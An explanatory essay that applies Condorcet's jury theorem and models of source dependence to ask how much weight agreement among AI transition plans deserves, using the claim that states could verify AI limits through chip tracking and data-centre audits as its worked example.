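# How Much Agreement Among AI Transition Plans Is Worth When Their Authors Are Not Independent

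## The jury theorem and why it is applied to AI plans

An AI transition plan is a published proposal for how developers or governments should get from today's AI to superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task) without a catastrophe. In Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation and not a forecast, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Six people wrote the plan and released it in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The previous November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, drafted a treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Here too the United States and China take the lead, at the head of a coalition whose members would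 limit the size of AI training runs and restrict the riskiest kinds of research. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* compares the main plans.

The plans differ on a good deal, including how long to wait, but they also overlap. The overlap can seem like evidence that a shared recommendation is right, because people who disagree about so much would be unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

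The argument is more persuasive when the parties are open rivals, as in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, where two camps listed what they agree on. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, holds that AI could transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology* expects something closer to the slow spread of electricity. Both camps want independent audits of AI developers, both would keep current AIs from running critical systems on their own, and both want governments to watch for a secret burst of AI-driven AI research. They want legislation that would be sensible in either future, and they do not claim that their agreement makes them right. But a reader can easily draw that conclusion, and whether it is justified is a question of probability with a long history.

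### Condorcet's theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet took it up in 1785, in a book whose title, as Swetz and Barnett translate it, begins *Essay on the Application of the Analysis of Probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern form of his result. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is above one half. The votes are independent, so learning that some members voted correctly tells you nothing about whether the others did. Under these premises the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. (The group has an odd number of members throughout, to rule out ties.)

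A voter's competence, p, is only the probability that they get a given kind of yes-or-no question right, so one person can have a high p on some kinds of question and a low p on others. For example, a juror may be right about most defendants but wrong about most of those accused by a convincing liar.

The calculation is short. In a group of n voters, the probability that exactly h are right is C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, where C(n, h) counts the ways of choosing which h voters those are. The majority is right whenever h exceeds n/2, so one adds up those cases:

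P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over all h > n/2

Suppose each voter is right with probability p = 0.6. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. This rises to 73% with nine voters and about 98% with 101, although each voter is still right only 60% of the time.

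Adding two voters to a group changes the majority verdict only if the leading side was ahead by one vote and both new voters oppose it. The change can correct a wrong verdict or overturn a right one, but corrections are more likely when p, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, so the majority becomes more accurate. For example, when a group grows from one voter to three at p = 0.6, the new voters correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the increase in accuracy from 60% to 64.8%.

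The limit of 1 follows from the law of large numbers. Independent votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the truth with probability p, so the share of correct votes approaches p as the number of voters grows. At p = 0.6, the standard deviation of that share is 16 percentage points for nine voters and 5 points for 101. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below one half, which is 10 points under p. This is fairly common with nine voters but rare with 101, where it takes a shortfall of about two standard deviations.

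When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Voters who are right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35% of the time in groups of three, 27% in groups of nine and about 2% in groups of 101. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* reports a theoretical reason to doubt that such groups last, which is that people who notice they do worse than chance can reverse their judgments. But they need feedback to notice. Weather forecasters get it every day, but nobody has yet lived through a transition to superintelligence, so people who write AI plans have no such feedback to correct themselves by.

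### What an observed agreement is worth

So far the question has been how often a majority of a certain size is right, which is what a court's designer would ask. A reader of AI plans, by contrast, already knows how the votes fell and wants to know how far they should change her belief. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, distinguishes these two questions, which have different answers even for the same nine voters.

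Suppose all nine say yes. If yes is the correct answer, this happens with probability 0.6⁹, or about 1%. If no is correct, all nine have made a mistake, which happens with probability 0.4⁹, or about 0.026%. Unanimity is rare in both cases, but it is some 38 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. That factor is the likelihood ratio, and for n unanimous, independent voters of equal competence it is

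(p/(1 − p))ⁿ

which at p = 0.6 and n = 9 is 1.5⁹ ≈ 38.

Multiplying the odds on the claim before the vote by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. With nine independent votes in favour and none against, someone who began at even odds ends at 38 to 1, a probability of 97.5%. Someone who began at 10% ends at about 81%, and someone who began at 1% ends at only 28%.

List shows that if the nine split, only the margin matters, meaning the number of votes for the claim minus the number against. This margin replaces n as the exponent in the formula. For nine voters at p = 0.6 and a reader who starts from even odds, the results are as follows.

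| Split | How often it occurs | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 42% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 6–3 | 33% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 7–2 | 18% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 8–1 | 6% | 17 | 94% |
| 9–0 | 1% | 38 | 97.5% |

The 73% from Condorcet's theorem is the average of the last column, weighted by how often each split occurs. It is the right number for someone who knows only that a majority was in favour, but it is too low for a 9–0 vote and too high for a 5–4 vote, which carries no more weight than a single voter. Each vote against cancels one vote in favour, so the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. List compares a jury of 12 that votes 12–0 with a jury of 1,000 that votes 507–493. If the jurors are equally competent, the larger jury provides stronger evidence because its margin is 14 rather than 12. A count of the AI plans in favour of a proposal therefore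 means little without a count of those against.

The likelihood ratio is very sensitive to p because the exponent magnifies any error in p. Nine unanimous voters give a ratio of 1.4 if p is 0.51, 38 if p is 0.6, and nearly 20,000 if p is 0.75. In List's table, a reader who starts at even odds and wants 99% certainty needs a margin of 115 votes at p = 0.51, 12 at p = 0.6 and 5 at p = 0.75. Nobody has measured p for people who write AI transition plans.

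One can try to estimate p from the vote itself. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat every value of p between one half and 1 as equally likely at the outset and let the votes revise that. A unanimous vote then supports the claim and also suggests that the question was easy for these voters. For n unanimous votes their model gives the claim a probability of 1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹. For nine votes that is 99.9%, compared with 97.5% at a fixed p of 0.6. But they also point out that unanimity in a small jury, where everyone sits close together, may come from groupthink. Nine independent voters with 60% competence would be unanimous only about once in a hundred votes, so when nine sources agree, they are probably either much more competent than that or not independent. The first explanation is a reason for more confidence in the claim, and the second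 is a reason for less.

A unanimous vote can also be weak evidence when the voters have had no contact with each other. The formula assumes that voters are as good at recognising a true claim as at rejecting a false one. List drops this assumption later in his paper, and the likelihood ratio for a unanimous yes becomes (p₁/(1 − p₀))ⁿ, where p₁ is the probability of voting yes when yes is correct and p₀ the probability of voting no when no is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that each plan's author would recommend slowing AI down 95% of the time if slowing down is right, and 90% of the time if it is wrong. (List requires both p₁ and p₀ to exceed one half, which rules out such a voter, but the arithmetic still works.) Each recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Nine of them have a combined ratio of about 1.6, which moves a reader from 50% to 62% confidence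 that slowing down is right.

### Independence and error correlation

All these figures come from multiplying one source's ratio by the next, which is valid only if the sources are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Everything else depends on this premise, and it is the hardest one to believe for published AI plans.

People's judgments can be dependent even when they do not influence one another. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, so each is more likely to be right if the witnesses were honest and wrong if they lied. If one juror turns out to be right, the evidence is more likely to have been good, and the other jurors are more likely to be right too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot courtroom among the common causes that make judgments dependent in this way.

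Candidates are easy to find among the AI plans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its agreement opens with the claim that superhuman AI built with present methods will most likely end in catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text. For the dangers of going too fast, it refers readers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. One post by one contributor proves little about how Plan A's six authors formed their views, but a mistake in one plan could turn up in the other through this kind of link.

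Séb Krier, who worked for the UK government in 2018, wrote that Plan A shows how far the AI safety field suffers from a "monoculture problem". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan's recommendations are not what the field has been repeating since 2018, and asks where else anyone had seriously proposed Total Research Transparency, the plan's scheme for opening up AI research to public view. That is a fair answer to a charge of unoriginality, but it doesn't show that the plan was reached independently. A group can reach a new proposal from assumptions it shares with the rest of the field, and if those assumptions are false, the new proposal fails along with the old ones.

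Even the rivals who signed *Common Ground* did not reach their judgments independently. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft from conversations with them, and the others then reworked it until all could sign. Their opposed views of the long run make it less likely that they share every error, but the text is a negotiated document rather than a set of separate verdicts.

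Error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two sources tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. At ρ = 0 one source's success tells you nothing about the other's. At ρ = 1 they are always right together and wrong together, as a newspaper and its reprint would be. It leaves each source's own competence untouched. Two sources with p = 0.6 are each right 60% of the time whatever ρ is, and ρ only affects how their successes and failures line up. The formula for two sources is simple:

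P(both right) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

P(both wrong) = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0, two sources are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and moves a reader from even odds to 69%. At ρ = 0.5, they are both right 48% of the time and both wrong 28% of the time. They agree more often, 76% of the time instead of 52%, but the ratio falls to 1.7 and the reader reaches only 63%. At ρ = 1 they always agree, the ratio is 1.5, and the reader reaches 60%, the same as with one source. Unanimity among nine sources also has a ratio of 1.5 at ρ = 1, compared with 38 if the sources are independent.

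## Fixing the question and recording what each plan says

Every formula so far works only if the question has a right answer and all the sources answer that same question. "We should slow AI down" meets neither condition. Before weighing the agreement, a reader has to find a claim that the advice depends on and that can be true or false, then check which plans assert it.

### Why votes for "slow down" don't add up

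MIRI's draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of the computation used to train a model. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The ban would cover runs as large as those used for some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could last for decades.

Plan A proposes a different kind of slowdown. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China develop AI as fast as they can without compromising on safety. They jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses. Their economies grow at double-digit and even triple-digit yearly rates. Alexander expects the world to change much faster under this slowdown than the plan's critics imagine it would without one.

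Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and he thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A count of those who favor slowing down would include both Amodei and MIRI, although he rejects the halt that MIRI proposes.

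*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. It also lists reasons someone might want a slowdown, including data centres' electricity use, lost jobs, inequality and cyberattacks. A person worried about electricity use and a person worried about extinction give the pollster the same answer, but the first person's answer is not evidence about extinction.

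MIRI's recommendation to halt, for example, rests on a factual premise, a forecast and a value judgment. The premise is that present training methods do not produce AIs that reliably share human interests. The forecast is that nobody is likely to solve this problem before someone builds the first superintelligence. The value judgment is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Another author can recommend a halt while rejecting any one of these. Someone who trains AI models for a living may have a high p on training methods but no special authority on how much risk a society should accept.

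### Can a recommendation be correct?

The jury theorem applies only when a correct answer exists independently of the vote. The Scottish economist Duncan Black doubted that political choices have one. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), he argued that one can at least conceive of a test for whether a judge reached the right verdict on an accused person, but he could conceive of no such test for an election. He therefore thought it meaningless to speak of the probability that a voter's opinion is correct. If he is right, p is undefined for authors who recommend a slowdown, and their agreement is only evidence of what they want.

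Some defenders of democracy disagree. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986), treats votes as judgments about the common good, which a majority can get right or wrong. The theorem can then apply, but the agreement of nine authors would be evidence that a slowdown serves the common good as those authors understand it. A reader with a different idea of the common good would learn less from it.

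A reader of AI plans can get around much of this dispute, because a good part of any recommendation is a claim about means. MIRI's researchers call the need for a ban on some AI research, the least popular part of their agreement, "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one". They argue that anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence must also stop the research aimed at it, because better algorithms would otherwise make up for limits on computing power. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ would match one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Readers can check whether the ban is necessary for preventing superintelligence even if they don't want to prevent it.

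The value judgments are harder to avoid. Suppose two people agree that racing ahead carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that a slowdown would remove it. One thinks the catastrophe would be five times as bad as the slowdown, so she would slow down only if the risk were above 20%. The other thinks it would be 100 times as bad, so his threshold is 1%. She therefore advises racing ahead and he advises a slowdown, even though they agree on the facts. With the same thresholds, they would both recommend a slowdown if she put the risk at 50% and he put it at 2%, despite their very different estimates of the risk.

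Objections should also be recorded by the question they address. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics who called Plan A's chip tracking a "global panopticon". Those critics object to the surveillance that verification would involve. They could still think verification would work, and perhaps some of them fear it for that reason, so their objection should not be counted as a judgment that it is infeasible.

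### The working claim

The claim to test is that *rival states could verify limits on advanced AI development by tracking chips and auditing data centres*. This is a factual claim that the more ambitious international plans depend on, and events could one day settle it. But several of its words are ambiguous, and who counts as agreeing with it depends on how those words are read.

In the working claim, "could" refers to ability, not willingness. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal. He may be right, but the working claim may still be true.

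The "could" in the working claim also needs a date. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. Alexander's account of Plan A is consistent with this, since he says its monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. In the working claim, "could" therefore means within a few years of a serious effort.

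The limits in question are on computing power, and the UN's science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why. Even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, and the techniques for looking inside a model are not yet good enough to prove anything to another party. Computing power is more promising because chips are physical objects and the big data centres that hold most of them are hard to hide. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capabilities. If he is right, a promise to keep models below some level of ability might be impossible to check even where a limit on chips could be checked.

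Finally, "verify" cannot mean catching everything, so in the working claim, states can verify a limit if they would detect any breach large enough to matter in time to respond to it. The Plan A team estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a rival who hid the rest would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. MIRI's researchers would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and they stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. In a world with 10 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be 150,000. The two groups would therefore set different standards for the same inspection.

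### What the texts support

In the table below, "yes" means that the text, or a close account of it, makes the claim in this sense and describes how the checking would work. "Different sense" means that the text uses the same words or proposes the same equipment for another purpose.

| Text | Position | Passage relied on |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) | Yes | Alexander's account: both governments trace 98.5% of existing chips and send auditors to each other's licensed data centres |
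| MIRI's draft agreement (November 2025, conference version 2026) | Yes, with conditions | Verification "is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized" |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) | Different sense | Chip tracking keeps chips from terrorists; AI-run inspections of rivals are "speculative but increasingly plausible" |
| Amodei's two essays (September and November 2026) | Different sense | Evaluators inside companies provide "verifiability"; checking other states is one of "the challenges" |
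| *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), a study | Yes | Verifying rules on data-centre AI appears possible within a few years |

MIRI answers yes in the most detail. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether the chips are training new models or only running old ones, at first through continuous physical access and later, if the engineering works, through tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. This depends on governments acting soon and on AI continuing to need large amounts of computing power. The researchers see early signs that the second condition may be weakening. They also admit it's hard to predict how well the measures would stop covert projects.

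Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the hardest plan to classify. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance, and they call a treaty without verification "toothless". They would track chips through export licences and end-use checks, as with enriched uranium, to keep them away from rogue actors. But they also expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections from rivals, and they imagine AIs that would examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether it complies. Counting these inspections as data-centre audits could justify a weak yes. "Different sense" seems the better reading, because the chip tracking is aimed at rogue actors and they themselves call the inspections speculative.

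Amodei wants independent evaluators, with the same sort of access as employees, to verify that a company follows its own safety practices, and he asks governments to require this of other frontier developers too. For rival states, he proposes attempting coordination "to the extent this is possible". He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Export controls require someone to know where chips go, but they are meant to deny chips to a rival, not to let the rival prove that it uses them within agreed limits.

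The table omits RAND's paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), because it does not propose one plan. It surveys existing strategy documents, sets out six archetypal strategies and ends with some no-regret steps. Mazarr and Agachi do not necessarily recommend the archetypes they describe. The table includes the Oxford study instead. That study isn't a transition plan either, but it assesses the working claim directly, and its authors could have concluded that verification would fail.

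The result is two plans in favour, two that use the terms differently and none against.

### Entry conditions

The "no" column may be empty more because of who writes plans than because of anything about verification. An entry condition is a belief that someone must hold to write such a plan at all, so agreement on it is guaranteed. The clearest example is the belief that superintelligence could arrive soon. Alexander writes that if the world is merely on course for a few impressive AI innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of it really matters. People who expect that slower future have little reason to spend a year on a plan for superintelligence.

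A calculation shows how much evidence this removes. Suppose that 1,000 people are qualified to write a plan, and that each has a 60% chance of being right about whether superintelligence is near. On average, 600 of them will believe it is near if it is, and 400 will if it isn't. Suppose also that 2% of the people who believe it is near write a plan, compared with 0.05% of those who doubt it.

If superintelligence is near, believers write 12 plans and doubters write 0.2 on average, so 98.4% of plans come from believers. If it is not near, the figures are 8 and 0.3, and the share is 96.4%. One plan by a believer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.984/0.964, or about 1.02. Nine such plans have a combined ratio of 1.2, which moves a reader from even odds to 55%. If nine people picked at random from the same 1,000 all believed that superintelligence is near, the ratio would be 38, as calculated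 earlier.

In general, if b₁ is the share of qualified people who believe a claim when it is true, b₀ the share who believe it when it is false, and q how often a doubter writes a plan for each time a believer does, the ratio for one plan in favour is

[b₁/(b₁ + q(1 − b₁))] ÷ [b₀/(b₀ + q(1 − b₀))]

At q = 1, when doubters write as often as believers, this is b₁/b₀, or 1.5 in the example. It falls to 1 as q approaches zero. The example also suggests that the number of plans could be evidence, since 12 is more than 8. But using that number would require knowing how many people considered writing a plan and didn't, which nobody records.

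A count of plans misses doubters who wrote something other than a plan. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called Plan A a work of fantasy because it presumes that the United States makes only good decisions. Another asked how the plan would change if AI progressed at a different rate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* grants that progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but finds it less clear how much this would accelerate AI or how severe the risks are. It then lists preparatory policies. The *AI as Normal Technology* camp, which expects AI to spread slowly, likewise wrote about its common ground with its rivals rather than a timetable for superintelligence. Anyone using agreement to judge whether superintelligence is near would have to include these people, and most of the agreement would then disappear.

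The working claim has a milder version of the same problem. Someone who thinks verification is impossible is unlikely to draft a treaty that depends on it, so among treaty proposals alone q is close to zero. But doubters can still write other kinds of plan. Hendrycks and colleagues, who think a treaty would fail without verification mechanisms that do not yet exist, proposed deterrence. If doubters write half as often as believers, the ratio for one plan in favour is about 1.3 instead of 1.5. The Oxford study is also worth more than its single row suggests, because a negative answer would have been publishable too. Some selection probably remains even there, since people who consider verification hopeless are unlikely to study it.

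### Three ways to miscount

Silence is easily mistaken for agreement. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Neither reply mentions whether China and the United States could check each other's data centres. Adding both men to the two plans in favour gives four votes instead of two. If the sources are independent and p = 0.6, a reader who began at even odds then ends at 84% instead of 69%. A silent source should not count as a yes. It should not count as a no either, because authors leave out things they believe. Alexander reports that the Plan A team moved its ideas about sharing out galaxies from the main text to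 an epilogue and a supplement, for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington.

A second mistake is to treat a political compromise as a belief. MIRI's researchers would let existing chips stay in use, although they say that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They describe this choice as a balance between political viability and efficacy, so it would be wrong to cite them as believing that leaving the chips in place is safest. Sometimes the compromise is harder to see. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to" hold that careful companies can make AI's risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists other readings, including a marketing ploy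 before Anthropic sells shares to the public, but takes Amodei at his word.

Motives are hard to prove, and a convenient belief can be sincere and true. It is more useful to ask whether the author would have written the same sentence if the claim were false. If so, the sentence has a likelihood ratio near 1, whatever the author privately thinks. By this test, the preparatory policies Noahpinion proposes are little evidence that AI is dangerous. One reason it gives for them is fear that a public backlash against AI will produce bad laws, such as broad bans on new data centres, and that reason would hold even if AI's direct risks were small.

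The last mistake is to match words instead of measures. "Verifiability" in Amodei's essay and verification in MIRI's treaty look like the same proposal, but the table separates them. "Slowing" can also mean different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares limits on inputs to AI development, such as computing power, with rules that delay the release of finished models. The article classes only the limits on inputs as pacing, because a company that delays a release can keep building more capable models in the meantime. This difference matters a lot for the working claim. An auditor in a data centre could catch a training run that exceeds a limit on computing power, but would find no sign of a delayed release, since the chips would be just as busy.

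## How shared origins make judgments dependent

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both support the working claim about verifying AI limits. How much Plan A's support adds to MIRI's depends on whether a single mistake could have led both teams to support the claim.

### Four meanings of independence

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects. The simplest diagram of a trial has an arrow from the truth about the defendant to each juror's opinion. A more realistic one has arrows from the truth to the evidence, such as fingerprints, and from the evidence to the jurors' opinions. A path through the fingerprints connects the jurors' opinions even though no arrow runs directly between them, so a mix-up at the laboratory would mislead all the jurors.

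Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) uses diagrams like these to separate four conditions that people call "independence". The conditions differ in what you hold fixed when you check whether one opinion still tells you anything about another.

Two sources are unconditionally independent if, with nothing else held fixed, one's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's. Competent sources almost never meet this condition. Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time and you start from even odds. At first, the chance that the second source will say yes is 50%. Once the first says yes, it rises to 52%, because yes is now more likely to be the correct answer. Sources that are right more often than chance will tend to agree, so you should expect some agreement among AI plans if their authors are competent.

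State-conditional independence means that opinions are independent once the truth (the "state" of the world) is held fixed. It fails when anything besides the truth affects more than one opinion. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes jurors think better of a defendant. Even if you know he is innocent, one juror saying "innocent" is evidence that the sun is out, and so that the next juror will say the same.

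Common-cause-conditional independence means that opinions are independent once everything that affects two or more of them is held fixed. It is the easiest of the four to defend, since it holds whenever no opinion causes another. But a jury theorem is about whether votes are correct, and independent votes need not be independently correct. Suppose jurors learn that a defendant bought cyanide. The purchase affects both their opinions and the truth, because it made the poisoning possible. If 70% of such buyers are guilty and each juror independently votes to convict 90% of them, guilty or not, each juror is right 66% of the time. Two jurors would both be right 44% of the time if their successes were independent, but they are both right 57% of the time. The cost of advanced chips may play the same part in AI plans, because it makes verification easier and also leads authors to believe that verification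 is practical.

Problem-conditional independence holds both the common causes and the truth fixed, which avoids the cyanide problem. It can still fail if the opinions, or things that affect only one opinion each, help to bring about the truth. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, two suspects will hold a secret meeting only if both leave home at noon, and a different agent watches each house. If each suspect leaves half the time and you know that no meeting took place, the chance that the second suspect left is one in three. It falls to zero if the first agent reports that the first suspect left. You can then predict the second agent's report from the first's, although nothing connects the agents. Forecasts that the United States and China will sign a verification treaty could also fail the condition, because an influential plan might help to bring the treaty about. The working claim is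 safer because it concerns what states could do, not what they will do.

| Condition | What you hold fixed | When it holds, if no opinion causes another | Supports a jury theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing | There are no common causes | No |
| State-conditional | The truth | The truth is the only common cause | Yes, Condorcet's |
| Common-cause-conditional | All common causes | Always | Not by itself |
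| Problem-conditional | The truth and all common causes | The opinions and their private causes do not jointly produce the truth | Yes, a weaker one |

Condorcet's theorem assumes state-conditional independence, which is implausible for people who work in one field and read the same papers. Problem-conditional independence is more realistic, but under it the majority's accuracy rises towards the share of questions on which the evidence is not misleading, not towards 1, as the group grows.

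### Four routes to dependence

Two authors can become dependent by sharing evidence, sharing assumptions, one adopting the other's conclusion, or adjusting to each other in turn. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) warn in *The problem of dependency* that different causes can produce the same pattern of agreement on one occasion and different patterns on the next. A correlation between two authors therefore isn't enough to identify its cause.

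For shared evidence, they give the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who each tell you that a storm is coming. A weather report is right 80% of the time, and the figures fit friends who each pass on a report correctly 80% of the time. You start out thinking a storm is 50% likely, and hearing from Alex raises that to 68%. Jessie's agreement raises it to 82% if the two read separate reports, but only to 76% if they read the same one. Agreement based on the same report still adds something because it makes it more likely that Alex read the report correctly, but it cannot correct a mistake in the report. Similarly, suppose MIRI and the Plan A team had both taken their count of the world's chips from the same sales estimates. If those estimates missed a large number of smuggled chips, both teams would overestimate what inspectors could find.

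Shared assumptions can make people's judgments dependent even when they have no evidence in common. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. If they all judge a chicken to be male, you should be 90% confident that it is, the same as if only one of them had looked. If one person using an equally reliable method, based on head movements, judges it to be female, your confidence that it is male should fall to 50%.

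The AI plans share one such assumption, that building the most advanced AI will keep requiring large amounts of computing power in a few places. MIRI's treaty and Plan A's chip audits both depend on it. If someone found a way to train such systems on ordinary scattered computers, both plans would fail for the same reason, however carefully each team had worked. A shared assumption like this can also affect more questions than a wrong sales estimate, which affects only those that depend on the number of chips.

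When one author adopts another's conclusion, an arrow runs directly from one opinion to the other, and none of the four conditions is guaranteed. Elon Musk's "Dario is right" may be a case of this, or Musk may have reached the same view earlier on his own. A person can also adopt the conclusion of a group. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends, who work independently, for the answer to a logic problem and takes the most popular answer. If each friend is right 60% of the time, Dawn is right about 65% of the time. But if you already know what the three friends said, you learn nothing from her answer. A review article that endorses whatever most AI plans recommend is in Dawn's position. It could be a good guide for someone who reads nothing else, but it should not count as another plan in favour of those recommendations.

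When authors publish in turn and take earlier conclusions into account, they can produce an information cascade, in which people rationally follow those before them and ignore what they know themselves. Suppose nine authors publish one after another on a yes-or-no question. Each studies it privately, gets the right answer 60% of the time, and then reads the earlier conclusions without the reasoning behind them. She publishes whichever answer now seems more probable, or her own if the two are equally probable. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own study says no, because two studies favor yes and only one favors no. The fourth knows that the third would have said yes in any case, so she learns nothing from the third's answer and faces the same choice. The same is true of each later author, so all nine say yes.

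The nine authors' agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5², or 2.25, because only the first two answers carry information. It raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 69%, while agreement among nine independent authors would raise it to 97.5%. If the claim is false, there is a 16% chance that the first two authors both endorse it, and then the other seven do too. The later seven authors' own research might all have pointed the other way, and no reader would know. An author writing now on how to slow AI down has seen two plans that rely on chip tracking. If her own research leaves her in some doubt, she may reasonably defer to them, and a reader who then counts three plans in favour would be treating her deference as independent evidence.

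A group whose members influence each other can still judge better than one member alone. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model voters who repeatedly copy a randomly chosen member of their group, which includes some fixed voters who never change their answers. With three fixed voters who are right and two who are wrong, an ordinary voter is right 60% of the time in the long run. As the number of ordinary voters grows, the chance that their majority is right approaches about 69%, whereas independent voters would approach certainty. With 30 fixed voters who are right and 20 who are wrong, that chance approaches about 92%, so copying does less damage when more people in the group hold views they didn't copy.

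Mutual adjustment is also the hardest route to analyse. The negotiated text of *Common Ground* has influences running in both directions, and standard causal diagrams don't allow loops. Pilditch and colleagues find a problem even without loops. Suppose you hear about the storm only from Danny, who spoke to Alex and Jessie. To work out how much weight to give what Danny says, you need to know how far he allowed for Alex and Jessie having read the same weather report. You can't get that number from the diagram, so you have to supply it yourself.

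### Counting one report twice

The most common mistake with shared evidence is to count another person's opinion as new evidence when it rests on something you have already read. Suppose Alice wants to know whether AGI (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can) will arrive within 20 years. She starts at even odds and reads a report that is three times as probable if the answer is yes as if it is no. Her odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

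Bob also starts at even odds, reads the same report and reaches 75%. He then learns that Alice is at 75% and multiplies his odds by three again, which takes him to 9 to 1, or 90%. But Alice knows nothing that he doesn't, so he should have stayed at 75% unless he was worried that he had misread the report. In that case her agreement is some reassurance, like Jessie's.

The error grows quickly if others repeat it. Carol reads the report, then multiplies in Alice's 3 to 1 and Bob's 9 to 1, and reaches 81 to 1. A fourth person who does the same with all three of their odds reaches 6,561 to 1, which is near certainty, although the one report behind all these odds justifies only 75%.

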